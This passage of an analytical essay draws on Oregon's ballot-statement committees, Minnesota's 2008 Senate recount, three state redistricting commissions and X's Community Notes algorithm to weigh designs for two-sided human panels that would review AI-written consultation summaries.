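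In *MacAfee v. Paulus* (1980), the Oregon Supreme Court also considered what a committee should do when a measure's meaning is in doubt. One petitioner wanted the committee's statement to exempt mouse, rat and gopher traps from a proposed ban on animal traps, and another wanted it to say that such traps would need a permit. The court left the wording alone. It said that a clear explanation of an unclear measure may not be impartial, and that it may be better to admit the doubt. The equivalent for a consultation summary is to report that respondents disagreed, which the Canadian report rarely did.

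### How often committees deadlock or end up in court

Nobody appears to have counted how often committees fail to agree or how often people challenge their statements. The annotations to the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 251* list ten court decisions on these sections from 1974 to 2000, some of them about procedure. The court modified the statement in at least four. These figures don't give a failure rate, because the list covers only disputes that reached the court, and not all of those. For example, it omits *Teledyne Wah Chang Albany v. Powell*, in which the Oregon Supreme Court accepted some of a company's objections and rewrote the text.

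The list also omits the Oregon Supreme Court's *Ferrara v. Riley* (1986), in which the judges expected challenges to be common and noted that the committees had no staff or money to defend their work. The legislature now has to provide administrative help, but members can still be named in a lawsuit, as Sizemore's colleagues were. A government that recruited volunteers to review its summaries would need to decide who would defend the volunteers if they were sued.

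### Legislators take over the task

Oregon still generally uses the five-member committee, but in 2026 legislators bypassed it for a referendum on parts of a transportation tax law. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1599* (2026) moved the vote from November to May and assigned the explanatory statement to a joint legislative committee. For this measure only, it also removed the fallback and the right to ask the Supreme Court for a different statement. The committee that handled the bill had the draft statement on its agenda the same evening, according to the Oregon Legislature's *Joint Special Committee on Referendum Petition 2026-302* (2026). The committee advanced the bill 5–3 along party lines, according to Philomath News' *Democratic Oregon lawmakers advance bill to move transportation tax referendum to May*.

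Some legislators want to use this approach more widely. *HB 3390 A Staff Measure Summary* (Leoni, 2025) describes an earlier bill, which did not become law, that would have made a joint legislative committee responsible for the statements on a range of measures. Democrats put forward another proposal in December 2026, according to *Oregon Dems seek more control over ballot referrals* (Maldonado, 2026). Four legislators from the majority party and two from the minority would explain any law passed in 2027 that citizens challenged by referendum, according to *Defending Democracy… Until the People Disagree*, a blog post by bensviewpoint that strongly opposes the plan. According to the post, Democrats defend the plan as bipartisan and point out that voters could still go to court.

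A 4–2 committee includes both parties, but if it can decide by simple majority, the party that passed the law can also write the law's official description. The change would define the sides by party instead of by position on the measure, and would remove the neutral member. It would also affect the statements that matter most to the majority, those on its own contested laws. A government that had promised to use two-sided panels would be similarly tempted to set them aside when a consultation went badly for it. Oregon's committees are established by statute, but legislators still needed only an ordinary bill to set them aside.

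### Using the design for AI summaries

Oregon's way of defining the sides would transfer fairly well to consultations. A ballot measure has named sponsors who can pick its supporters, while a consultation has no equivalent group to pick members for either side. But a consultation submission made before anyone knew there would be a panel is better evidence of a person's position than a volunteer form, on which anyone can claim to be an opponent.

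The word limit would also help, because five people can argue over every sentence of a 500-word text but could not realistically do so with the 81 pages of the British water review. A panel could concentrate on the page that a minister is most likely to read, though it would also have to compare that page with the longer sections it is based on.

The neutral tie-breaker is harder to judge. It would prevent the deadlocks that a mutual veto allows, but one supposedly impartial person would then decide the most disputed sentences, as officials already do for AI-assisted summaries. The panel would improve on that by adding an advocate for each side and a record of dissent, but the result would no longer need both sides' agreement. A government that used a tie-breaker could at least publish the reasons for a dissent, which Oregon does not do.

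Oregon's committees also write their own text, so members choose which points to include and can trade one phrase for another as they draft. Reviewers of an AI summary start with a finished text, so they would need the power to rewrite sentences as well as to accept or reject the whole summary.

The largest difference is in the source material. An Oregon committee explains one legal text, which the state prints in the same pamphlet as the explanation. All five members can read it in full, and so can the judges, who decided *Sollis* eight days after receiving the case. Nobody on a consultation panel could read 50,000 submissions, and neither could a judge on appeal. The panel would have to establish what the submissions contained before its members could argue about how to describe them.

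## The 2008 Minnesota Senate recount, in which rival campaigns checked the ballots

Oregon asks opponents to write a text together, while American election offices give them the simpler job of watching each other. Most other developed democracies leave elections to neutral officials, but US states deliberately include Democrats and Republicans at every level, from polling stations to the boards that certify results. In *Adversarial Election Administration*, the law professor Rebecca Green (2023) defends this arrangement. She imagines a recount room with one Republican and one Democrat at each table. Neither has to put party loyalty aside, because each looks for mistakes that would hurt her own candidate. Voters in both parties then have more reason to trust the count, since their own people watched it. Green compares this to a trial, where each lawyer argues for one client.

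Green concedes that the arrangement often falls short. Where one party dominates, there may be nobody from the other side to do the checking. Forty-eight states require poll workers from different parties, but local officials regularly report that they can't find enough of them. A partisan who holds a senior post alone can also go unchecked, as when Katherine Harris oversaw Florida's 2000 presidential election while co-chairing George W. Bush's campaign in the state. Evenly divided bodies such as the Federal Election Commission can deadlock, and some officials ignore the rules. In 2020, Republican members of a Michigan county board resisted certifying the result and gave way only after public pressure and the threat of legal action. Green's defence therefore relies on courts, or somebody else outside the two parties, to settle disputes that the partisans can't resolve.

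For most ballots in the 2008 Minnesota Senate recount, a rival campaign could object but a board made the decision. For one group of absentee ballots, though, an objection from either campaign was enough to keep a vote out of the recount.

### Challenges that a board decided

The Republican senator Norm Coleman led his Democratic challenger, Al Franken, by 215 votes out of about 2.92 million going into the recount. Minnesota law requires a hand recount when the margin is below half a percent. Its scanners can't read a ballot if the voter circled a name or put a tick outside the oval, so officials look at each ballot and decide what the voter intended. *Minnesota's Historic 2008 Election*, by the Minnesota Secretary of State, describes the procedure.

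Local officials in more than 80 counties and 30 cities counted the ballots in public, with observers from both campaigns at every location. An observer who disagreed with an official's reading of a ballot could challenge it, which sent the ballot to the State Canvassing Board. According to MPR News' *The election, part 4*, the board's five members were politically mixed. The chair was Mark Ritchie, the Democratic secretary of state. A Republican governor had appointed the two Supreme Court justices, an Independence Party governor had appointed one of the two local judges, and the other local judge had been elected.

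The hand count took a little over two weeks. No single person saw all the ballots or needed to, because each table's totals could be added to the rest. Two sides can check more material this way than any one reviewer could read, although few consultations would attract campaigns with the money and volunteers to do it.

*In the Eye of the Beholder?* (Kopko, McKinnon Bryner and colleagues, 2011) reports that Coleman's observers challenged 3,377 ballots and Franken's challenged 3,278. Together they challenged 6,655, or about one ballot in 440. The campaigns later withdrew most of these challenges, leaving fewer than 1,000, which the board ruled on in four days. The board decided only 14 ballots by a 3–2 vote, and those rulings did not all favour the same candidate.

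According to the Secretary of State's account, the campaigns agreed with local officials on 99.97% of ballots. That figure appears to count only the challenges that remained after the withdrawals, since 1,000 disputed ballots out of 2.92 million would give 99.97%. If every original challenge counts as a disagreement, the rate was about 99.77%, which implies more than six times as many disputes.

### How challenges multiplied in Sherburne County

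Many of the 6,655 challenges had little to do with doubt about what the voter meant. When the Star Tribune reporter Bob von Sternberg wrote about Sherburne County, observers there had challenged 801 of about 30,000 recounted ballots, nearly twelve times the statewide rate. A volunteer from a nonpartisan monitoring group told him there had been hardly any challenges in the morning. At one table, Coleman's observer had challenged two ballots, then put them back when a supervisor found nothing wrong.

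At about two in the afternoon, the number of challenges jumped. The volunteer saw 44 at one table, and at another he saw 35 from one side and 22 from the other. Most of the ballots he could see looked ordinary. "Once one challenges, the other follows," a county official explained. The surge ended the next day, apparently because representatives of the two parties talked and agreed to ease off. The county finished with 874 challenges, about 13% of the state's total.

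A campaign had little to lose by challenging a ballot, and a challenge could temporarily improve its publicity. The state's running totals left out challenged ballots until someone resolved them, as the Minnesota Secretary of State's *2008 General Election Results* shows. PBS News Hour's *Franken Takes Lead in Minnesota Senate Recount* (2008) reported that Franken led by 250 votes on 19 December. Coleman's spokesman replied that many ballots from withdrawn Franken challenges had not yet been added back to Coleman's total. A day later the lead was 49. According to MPR News' *The election, part 3*, both campaigns were holding one news conference after another to announce that they were ahead, so a favorable running total was useful to them.

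Officials pushed back against weak challenges. In Ramsey County, the elections manager, Joe Mansky, asked a Franken observer what was unclear about a ballot marked for Coleman. When a more senior observer defended the challenge, Mansky declared it frivolous and told the campaign to get a court order if it disagreed. State officials asked both campaigns to drop weak challenges, and the campaigns withdrew about 5,000. On the board's first day of rulings, Judge Kathleen Gearin scolded the campaigns for bringing ballots with one oval filled in and a tiny dot in the other. Hundreds of thousands of people followed the proceedings each day, so a campaign that persisted with a silly challenge would have had to defend it publicly and would have lost the ruling.

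### Absentee ballots that either campaign could block

Local officials had also rejected about 12,000 absentee ballots without opening them. State law allowed this for only four reasons: the name or address didn't match the application; the signature wasn't genuine or the certificate was incomplete; the voter wasn't registered; or the voter had already voted. Franken, who was behind in November, asked the board to look for ballots that officials had rejected by mistake. Coleman opposed the request.

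The board decided it had no power to order a review but asked counties to conduct one voluntarily. By 12 December, the places that had reported back had found 638 mistakes among 4,823 rejected envelopes, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Coleman v. Ritchie* (2009). Franken's campaign wanted votes, and its search for them exposed errors that officials had not corrected on their own, which is the kind of benefit Green expects from partisans.

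Coleman asked the Minnesota Supreme Court to keep these ballots out of the recount. The court's order of 18 December, *Coleman v. Ritchie* (2008), allowed officials to open an envelope only if the local officials and both candidates agreed that its rejection had been a mistake. The vote was 3–2, according to the Star Tribune's *A long way from over* (2008), and the two justices who sat on the canvassing board took no part.

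Justice Helen Meyer explained the majority's reasoning in the full opinion the following March. The law let county boards correct errors that were evident from the precincts' reported totals, but a wrongly rejected envelope doesn't appear in those totals. A dispute about one belonged in an election contest, a lawsuit in which a candidate can present evidence to judges. If everyone agreed about an envelope, there was no reason to wait for a trial. In its order, the court also warned both campaigns' lawyers that they could be penalized for objections made in bad faith.

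Justice Alan Page, who dissented, considered it perverse to let candidates decide which votes were valid, since they would care more about winning than about voters' rights. Citizens who had done everything the state asked of them could lose their votes "on the whim of the candidates and political parties". He also doubted that the court could punish a lawyer because a client refused to agree, when the client had no duty to agree.

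Justice Paul Anderson, the other dissenter, wrote that the majority had given each candidate "veto power". He also worried that a campaign could guess how somebody had voted and object for that reason. The ballots were sealed, but the return envelopes carried the voters' names, and campaigns kept detailed files on which elections people had voted in and how they had answered polls.

Officials eventually identified 1,346 wrongly rejected ballots, and the campaigns blocked 413 of them, or 31%. On 3 January 2009, state staff opened the other 933, which contained 481 votes for Franken and 305 for Coleman. That raised Franken's lead from 49 votes to 225.

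The Secretary of State's account doesn't show how many of the 413 objections came from each campaign or why they were made. Some may have reflected honest disagreement about a signature or a registration. But local officials had already concluded that all 413 ballots were valid, and nobody had to rule on the objections before certification. The blocked ballots also outnumbered Franken's lead. Coleman would have needed more than 319 of them, about 77%, to overtake him. The 933 opened ballots make that look unlikely, but the campaigns chose which ballots to block, so the two groups may have favored different candidates.

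### What the courts did afterwards

Coleman sued the day after the board certified Franken's lead. By then the candidates had largely traded positions. Coleman wanted another 4,800 rejected absentee ballots counted, while Franken's lawyer accepted that there were more mistakes but far fewer than Coleman claimed. Coleman had already asked the Supreme Court to have more ballots reviewed before certification, but the court left the matter to a later lawsuit (The Washington Times, 2009). Franken's campaign accused Coleman of looking only for ballots that would help him. Each candidate favoured a wider search when he was losing, apparently out of self-interest rather than principle, so one side always had a reason to look for uncounted votes.

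Three judges heard 142 witnesses over seven weeks and reviewed more than 5,000 rejected ballots. They ordered officials to send them 400, inspected these and had 351 counted, of which 198 went to Franken and 111 to Coleman. The agreement rule had therefore left at least 351 valid votes out of the certified result. The judges selected the 400 separately from the 413 that the campaigns had blocked, so we can't tell from their decision how many of the 413 were valid.

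| Stage of the count | Leader | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting of the canvassing board, 18 November | Coleman | 215 |
| After rulings on challenged ballots, 20 December | Franken | 49 |
| After the 933 agreed absentee ballots, 5 January | Franken | 225 |
| After the 351 ballots that judges ordered counted, April | Franken | 312 |

The lawsuit eventually produced a neutral decision, but it was slow. Franken did not receive his election certificate until the summer of 2009, and Minnesota had only one senator for about half a year. A voter whose ballot a campaign had blocked could in theory also have sued, but Justice Anderson pointed out that Minnesota law gave absentee voters no way to find out whether their votes had counted, and that they had only seven days after the canvass to file.

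### A default for when the campaigns disagreed

The officials and the campaigns worked out a different rule for damaged ballots. When an absentee ballot won't go through a scanner, two election workers from different parties copy it onto a fresh one and label both. A recount is supposed to use the originals, but in some precincts the number of originals didn't match the number of copies. In each of those precincts, the campaigns' representatives would try to agree on which set to count, and officials would count the originals if they could not.

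Under this rule, a campaign that refused to agree would only bring about a result everyone knew in advance, and could not remove a precinct's damaged ballots from the count. Neither side therefore had much to gain from obstruction, although a campaign that preferred the originals had no reason to compromise. Coleman later argued that the procedure had allowed some votes to count twice. The three judges found that he had not proved this and upheld the agreement his own representatives had made.

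A two-sided panel would benefit from a similar default. For example, if the sides could not agree on how to describe a theme, the summary could give the number of responses that raised it, followed by one sentence from each side.

### Objections that somebody reviews and objections that are final

The challenge process could withstand a great deal of bad behaviour. Observers in Sherburne County could object to hundreds of ordinary ballots, but this mainly wasted time, because the campaigns had to withdraw the objections or lose them in public. Under the absentee rule, however, an unjustified objection succeeded automatically, at least until somebody sued. The only restraint was the threat of penalties, which Page doubted the court could enforce. Community Notes, which publishes only what raters from opposing sides find helpful, has a similar weakness, because people can rate a note low to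 keep it from appearing.

The two processes are not a clean experiment. Observers could challenge any of 2.92 million ballots, most of them clear, while the absentee rule covered only 1,346 envelopes that had already caused problems. The envelopes would probably have drawn more disagreement under any rule. But regardless of how often people disagreed, an objection had a different effect in each process.

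The absentee rule is also closer to a two-sided panel, in which each side must accept the text. If either side could strike a sentence from a consultation summary, this would mainly hurt the respondents who had made that argument. Like the absentee voters, they would have no say in the decision and would probably never find out about it. A side with good information about public opinion could also work out which arguments were likely to persuade the minister and object to those.

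Minnesota's challenge process suggests an alternative. A reviewer could object to a particular sentence and cite the submissions that it misrepresents. The other side could accept the correction, and a small referee body could rule on any remaining disputes and publish its reasons. Its membership would matter. Minnesota's board included people with ties to different parties and still reached consensus on nearly every ballot. A losing side would find such a consensus harder to dismiss than a ruling by the ministry that ran the consultation. A mixed body would also be less exposed than Oregon's single neutral member. The drawback is that a summary could reach the minister while one side still rejected it, just as the board certified a result that Coleman then contested. A government would have to decide whether it wanted both sides' consent or only a fair hearing for their objections.

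### Why a ballot is easier to settle than a summary

The board only had to decide whether each ballot was a vote for Coleman, Franken or neither, and everything relevant was on the ballot. One voter wrote "flying spaghetti monster" all over a ballot but filled in Franken's oval correctly, so Franken got the vote. Another wrote in "lizard people", and the board did not count that ballot. Gearin was fairly sure that the voter hadn't meant it, but said "the rules are the rules". There is no comparable rule for deciding whether "many respondents were concerned" fairly describes 4,000 submissions.

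Clear rules reduce the influence of partisanship. Kopko and colleagues asked 340 students at Ohio State University to rule on challenges to ballots modelled on Minnesota's. Participants were more likely to favour their own party's candidate when they had a stake in the outcome and when their instructions for judging the voter's intent were vague. The researchers point out that real laws vary just as much as those instructions. Michigan counted only crosses and check marks, while Oregon excluded a vote only if the voter's choice was impossible to determine. An instruction to approve a summary if it is "fair" would be vaguer than either state's law.

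Asking reviewers to correct for their own bias is unlikely to solve this. McKenna's *Self-Awareness Processes in Motivated Reasoning* (2024) also used simulated ballot counts and found that people generally said politics influenced their decisions less than their peers thought it did. This supports Green's preference for having an opponent present over relying on a promise of neutrality, and is also a reason to give both reviewers precise instructions.

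Some parts of a consultation summary do resemble a ballot count, because deciding whether a response mentions a given theme is a small, separate judgement. Pairs of opposing reviewers could check a sample of these judgements against written definitions, but they would disagree much more often than the campaigns did. In the British test of Consult, two reviewers chose identical themes for a response only 65% of the time, whereas Minnesota's observers let the official reading stand for 99.77% of ballots. Part of that gap arises because a response can have several themes and the reviewers had to match on all of them. Even so, a referee body that could handle fewer than 1,000 ballots in four days might struggle with the disputes from one large consultation.

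Omissions are harder to detect in a summary, too. In one Minneapolis precinct, an envelope of 132 ballots went missing before the recount. Officials knew how many were missing because the scanner had counted them on election night, and the board used the scanner's total instead. Nobody has an independent total of the arguments in a consultation, so reviewers can't detect a missing theme by comparing totals.

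A mistake about one ballot also doesn't change any other ballot, but each sentence in a summary can affect how readers interpret the others. An accurate sentence about job losses reads differently after three paragraphs on economic growth than at the top of the page, so a summary can be slanted even if every sentence in it would survive a challenge. Reviewers who object one sentence at a time could correct false statements and wrong counts, but they would also need a way to object to the order and emphasis of the whole text.

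## Redistricting commissions that need votes from each party

Redistricting is the redrawing of electoral districts. US states usually do it once a decade, after the census, to keep the districts' populations equal. Whoever draws the lines can help a party, for example by packing its opponents' voters into a few districts or spreading them thinly across many.

In most states the legislature draws the district lines, so the majority party can favour itself. Michigan, California and Virginia gave the job to commissions that can adopt a map only with votes from both main parties. Oregon's committees differ in that one side can outvote the other with the support of a neutral fifth member.

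### The three voting rules

Michigan's 13-member commission has four Democrats, four Republicans and five people who belong to neither party. The *Constitution of Michigan of 1963* (Michigan Legislature) requires seven votes for a map, including at least two from each group. California's commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four others. The state constitution requires nine votes, including at least three from each group, according to a handout from the California Citizens Redistricting Commission (2012).

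Virginia's commission has eight legislators and eight citizens, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Constitution of Virginia* requires a map to get six votes from each group. The rule doesn't mention votes by party, but each party has four of the eight seats in both groups, so any six votes must include at least two from each party. A state Senate map also needs the votes of three of the four senators on the commission, so two senators from the same party can block it. The same applies to delegates and the House of Delegates map.

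| | Michigan | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 7 of 13 (54%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Fewest votes from each main party | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Fallback | Members rank each other's maps, with a random draw as a last resort | Experts chosen by the state Supreme Court | State Supreme Court |
| Result in 2021 | Adopted maps | Adopted maps | Deadlock |

Loyola Law School's *State Summary* describes California's fallback. Michigan and Virginia both require support from only half of each party's members. In Virginia, though, if only half of one party's members support a map, every member of the other party must support it too. In Michigan, the unaffiliated members can supply the remaining votes, so a map can pass even if half the Democrats and half the Republicans vote against it.

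### How the commissions voted in 2021

Two of Michigan's three maps passed with the votes of exactly two Democrats and two Republicans. On 28 December 2021, the commission adopted one of them, the state Senate map, by 9–4, with all five unaffiliated members also in favor. The other, the congressional map, passed 8–5, and the state House map passed 11–2 with only two Republicans opposed, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan citizen redistricting commission approves new legislative maps* (2022).

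The Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission's *Report on 2021 Redistricting* (2022) includes dissents from two members, Lange and Wagner, against all three maps. They must be the two Republicans who voted against the House map, since nobody else did. The other two Republicans therefore supplied the required votes every time, and either could have blocked any of the maps. A two-sided panel that needed approval from only half of each side would also depend on the members who were easiest to satisfy. Michigan at least lets dissenters publish their reasons with the commission's report.

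California's commission completed its maps as well, as it had a decade earlier, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *California Citizens Redistricting Commission*.

Virginia's commission hired one set of lawyers and mapmakers for each party. The Virginia Public Access Project's *2021 Redistricting Timeline* calls this a major impediment, because the two sets of advisers often interpreted election law differently, particularly on race. On 8 October, Democrats offered to start from a Republican map for the House of Delegates and a Democratic map for the Senate, according to Democracy Docket's *Redistricting Rundown*. Republicans refused, and the co-chair, Greta Harris, and other Democrats then walked out, leaving too few members to continue. Later that month, the commission split 8–8 along party lines over which congressional map to show the public, as Cardinal News reported. It gave up without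 voting on a final plan.

The state Supreme Court then appointed two experts, Sean Trende and Bernard Grofman, one nominated by each party's legislators, and told them to work together on a single set of maps. The court appointed them on 19 November and adopted their maps on 28 December, according to Loyola Law School's *In re Decennial Redistricting* (2021). The two experts had thus agreed in less than six weeks, after 16 commissioners had failed to. But neither was drawing his own district, and both worked for a court that could reject their maps.

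### Why Virginia deadlocked

One explanation is that half of Virginia's commissioners were legislators, who had an interest in the boundaries of their own districts. Michigan excludes recent candidates, party officers, lobbyists and politicians' employees, and draws its commissioners by lot from the remaining applicants. But for a party-line vote to split 8–8, Virginia's eight citizen members must also have voted with their parties. Legislative leaders had nominated those citizens, so a commission without legislators might still have split if the leaders had chosen its members. A government that let campaign groups nominate a panel's reviewers would run a similar risk.

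Virginia also had no unaffiliated members. On Michigan's Senate map, the Democrats and Republicans together split 4–4, and all five unaffiliated members voted in favor, giving the map a 9–4 majority. But unaffiliated members could not have overcome a party-line deadlock, because the map still needed two votes from each party. They may also help before the vote by proposing maps that neither party has drawn, although the vote counts can't show whether they did.

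Henry Chambers, a law professor at the University of Richmond, questioned the 75% threshold, asking why anyone would expect three-quarters of a commission to agree if the legislature could not, according to Cardinal News (2021). His objection applies best to maps with some support in both parties. On the 8–8 votes, a lower threshold would have helped only if it let one party win alone.

The fallback of having the court draw the maps may have mattered too. A Republican-controlled legislature had appointed most of the Virginia justices, and some Democrats feared what the court would do, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Commission Adjourns with No Maps* (2021). Virginia Places' *Redistricting in 2021* suggests that Republicans may have refused a deal because they expected a court-drawn map to harm incumbents less.

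A simple example shows why that expectation would block agreement. Suppose that sides A and B are dividing ten seats and that a proposed map gives them five each. If A expects six from the court, it loses a seat by agreeing, so it votes no even if the map is fair. A accepts a map that gives it x seats only if

x ≥ f_A − c_A,

where f_A is the number of seats A expects from the fallback and c_A is the number it would give up to avoid the delay and uncertainty. B, which gets the remaining seats, accepts only if 10 − x ≥ f_B − c_B. A map can meet both conditions only if

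f_A + f_B ≤ 10 + c_A + c_B.

| Seats A expects from the fallback | Seats B expects from the fallback | Seats each would give up to avoid it | Divisions both accept (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5–5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 6–4 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | None |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 5–5 or 6–4 |

If party A expects the court to give it six seats and party B expects to get four, a deal is possible, but only if B concedes what the court would have given A anyway. If A expects six and B expects five, at least one of them is too optimistic, and no map satisfies both. Agreement becomes possible again if the fallback is something both parties want to avoid.

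This account fits the Republicans' refusal, but the evidence about their motives is circumstantial. Todd Gilbert, who led the Republicans in the House of Delegates, said he would not approve the commission's work until the public had reviewed an actual map. Another Republican, Senator Bill Stanley, urged his colleagues to keep going. It was Democrats who walked out, even though their party had more reason to fear the court. They may have been less worried by then, because Democratic legislators had already passed the law that required the court to hire an expert from each party.

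If Republicans expected the court to protect incumbents, they were wrong. Trende and Grofman ignored where the 140 legislators lived, and half of them ended up in a district with at least one colleague.

California's fallback also goes through the state Supreme Court, but its commission agreed on maps, so this type of fallback does not cause deadlock by itself. The three commissions differed in their members, thresholds and fallbacks, so one round of maps is not enough to separate the effects of these differences.

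Michigan's fallback is the most useful model for a two-sided panel. If no map passes, each commissioner may submit one, and everyone ranks the submissions. The map with the most points wins, but a map by a Democrat or a Republican qualifies only if at least two commissioners from outside that party rank it in the top half. If no map qualifies, the Secretary of State picks one of the submissions at random. Neither party can be confident of winning, and members who want their map to win have to make it tolerable to others. Reviewers of a consultation summary could rank alternative wordings of a disputed paragraph this way. The random draw would be harder to defend, since it could give the minister the most slanted version.

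### The ruling on Detroit's districts

Michigan's Secretary of State, Jocelyn Benson, praised the state's redistricting commission for having "voted across party lines" (*Statement from Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson on the Redistricting Commission*, 2021). Two years later, in *Agee v. Benson*, three federal judges unanimously struck down 13 of its Detroit-area districts, seven in the House and six in the Senate, because the commission had drawn them predominantly on the basis of race, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause (Kethledge, 2023). Both maps had met the cross-party rule, the Senate map by 9–4 and the House map by 11–2.

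The commission had been trying to comply with the Voting Rights Act, which protects the ability of minority voters to elect candidates they prefer. Lisa Handley, a political scientist, advised members that Black voters in two Detroit-area counties could elect their preferred candidates in districts where they made up only about 35% to 40% of the total. She based her estimate on general elections. But Detroit is so strongly Democratic that the primary usually decides who wins, and Black and white Democrats who support the same candidate in November may prefer different ones in the primary.

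Bruce Adelson, the commission's voting rights lawyer, treated Handley's estimate as a target. He warned that a much higher Black share would count as illegal "packing". Members therefore stretched Detroit districts into mostly white suburbs while watching the racial percentages on a screen. The Black share of one House district fell from more than 75% to 44%. Detroit is almost 80% Black, but the commission drew every challenged district to be between 35% and 45% Black, except one that was 19%.

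The judges found no support for these limits in the Supreme Court's decisions. The commission also lacked adequate evidence that Black voters could elect their preferred candidates in the new districts. The judges ruled the districts invalid because the commission had no good legal reason for sorting voters by race.

The cross-party rule protected Democrats and Republicans from each other. The plaintiffs, 19 Black residents of Detroit, were worried about Democratic primaries, and a rule that counted votes by party gave them no veto. Commissioners noticed that their changes under the Voting Rights Act improved the maps' partisan fairness scores. One resident told them that Detroiters deserved to be represented by Detroiters, not "just people that might share [a] political party."

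More than 200 people spoke at that nine-hour hearing, and most were highly critical. The commissioners had therefore heard the main objection, but their lawyers told them in a closed meeting that much of the criticism was misinformed. In December, Handley admitted to the commission's chair, Rebecca Szetela, that "we simply do not know" what would happen in primaries. Szetela proposed changes on the day of the final vote, but another commissioner and the general counsel said there was no time.

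Virginia's rival lawyers made agreement harder, while Michigan's shared advisers gave every member the same bad advice. A two-sided panel would face a similar choice between separate and shared advice. If officials gave all the reviewers one briefing on how the AI had sorted the submissions, an error in it could mislead both sides, but separate briefings could leave them arguing about basic facts. As a compromise, officials could provide one shared briefing and let each side ask its own expert to check it before the panel met.

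Judge Janet Neff agreed with the result but considered the main opinion too harsh. She saw no bad intentions and thought the commissioners had worked hard at a very difficult task. She pointed out that legislators had drawn earlier maps in private, so nobody could know whether race had dominated those too. The commission had published more than 10,000 pages of transcripts, and the judges relied on them heavily. A panel that published its discussions would likewise help outsiders find mistakes that both sides had approved.

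The commission redrew the districts in 2024, and this time the cross-party rule delayed a House map. The map received nine of the 13 votes but failed at first because only one Republican supported it. Cynthia Orton, another Republican, switched her vote in the second round, according to News From The States' *Michigan redistricting commission finalizes revised state House voting map*.

### The redistricting fights of 2025 and 2026

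In 2025, President Trump pressed Texas to redraw its congressional districts to gain Republican seats. California's Democrats responded with Proposition 50, a ballot measure that replaced the commission's congressional map for the 2026, 2028 and 2030 elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Democrats crush GOP opponents in first test of new district maps* (2026). Voters approved the measure, and in November 2026 Democrats won all five seats they had targeted, leaving Republicans with four of the state's 52. Some analysts thought Democrats would have won those seats anyway. The commission's map had satisfied commissioners from both parties, but it was still replaced because of a redistricting dispute in another state.

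Virginia's voters narrowly approved a similar plan in April 2026. The state Supreme Court voided the vote 4–3 in May because legislators had not followed the procedure for amending the constitution, according to CityNews' *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down Democrats’ redrawn US House maps* (2026). The districts drawn for the court in 2021 remained in use. Democrats gained two seats in November, and Political Wire's *Virginia Democrats Won’t Rule Out New Maps* (2026) reports that key legislators may try again.

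Michigan still uses its commission's maps. Its constitution bars legislators from changing the commission or taking over its work, but voters could amend the constitution.

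## Community Notes, which publishes only what raters from opposing sides find helpful

Michigan's commissioners needed votes from both parties for three maps. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, applies a similar test to tens of thousands of notes a month. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write notes that correct a misleading post or add context to it, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X states on its help page that its staff cannot edit the notes.

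AI programs have written some of the notes since September 2025, so raters on X now do much the same job as a two-sided panel would. They judge a short AI-written text, which X publishes only if raters from opposing sides support it. X also releases the ratings and the code, which give researchers far more evidence about cross-party approval than they can get from any of the other institutions.

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. At first, a note qualified if 84% of its ratings were favourable, so a large group with the same politics could get a note approved by itself. Twitter replaced this rule in February 2022 with the algorithm described in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems.

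### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm counts a rating of helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

The constant μ reflects how favourably people rate notes in general. The rater term iᵤ is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The note term iₙ measures how helpful people find the note, after allowing for the other terms. The factors fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line that usually corresponds to left and right in politics. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

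X does not ask contributors about their politics. The algorithm uses only their ratings, searching for the values that most closely reproduce them. People who tend to approve the same notes end up close together on the line. A note normally needs a note term above 0.40 to appear publicly.

A small example shows why this favours agreement across sides. Suppose that raters on the left have a position of −1, raters on the right +1, and μ and iᵤ add up to 0.3 for everyone. Two notes each have twenty raters, eighteen of whom find the note helpful. For Note A, those eighteen are all on the left, and the other two are on the right. Note B has ten raters on each side, and nine on each side find it helpful.

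For note A, the model has to predict 1 on the left and 0 on the right:

0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0,

which gives iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = −0.5. For note B, the average rating is 0.9 on both sides:

0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.9 and 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.9,

which gives iₙ = 0.6 and fₙ = 0.

| | Helpful ratings | On the left | On the right | Note's position | Note term | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
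| Note A | 18 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Note B | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |

Both notes have 90% approval and would have passed the old 84% rule. Under the new rule, the model attributes much of note A's support to the note's position, so only note B appears.

If nobody on the right rates note A, the equations no longer have a single solution, because either a high note term or a position far to the left could explain the approval. The algorithm chooses between these explanations by penalizing large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on positions. Together, position and the note term must account for the 0.7 of each rating above the 0.3 baseline, and the total penalty is lowest when position contributes about 0.58 and the note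 term 0.12. A thousand more approvals from the left would barely change that split. In the two-note example, the penalties would lower both note terms somewhat without changing either result.

The algorithm does not require a majority on each side, so strong approval on one side can make up for lukewarm approval on the other. In the same simplified example, a note that everybody on the left and half the people on the right found helpful would get a note term of 0.45 and could appear. According to Selvam and colleagues, X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, and sometimes more. Because this minimum is a number of people rather than a share, it means little for a note with hundreds of ratings. A panel that needed seven approvals out of ten from each side would be stricter, since extra approval on one side could not make up for too little on the other.

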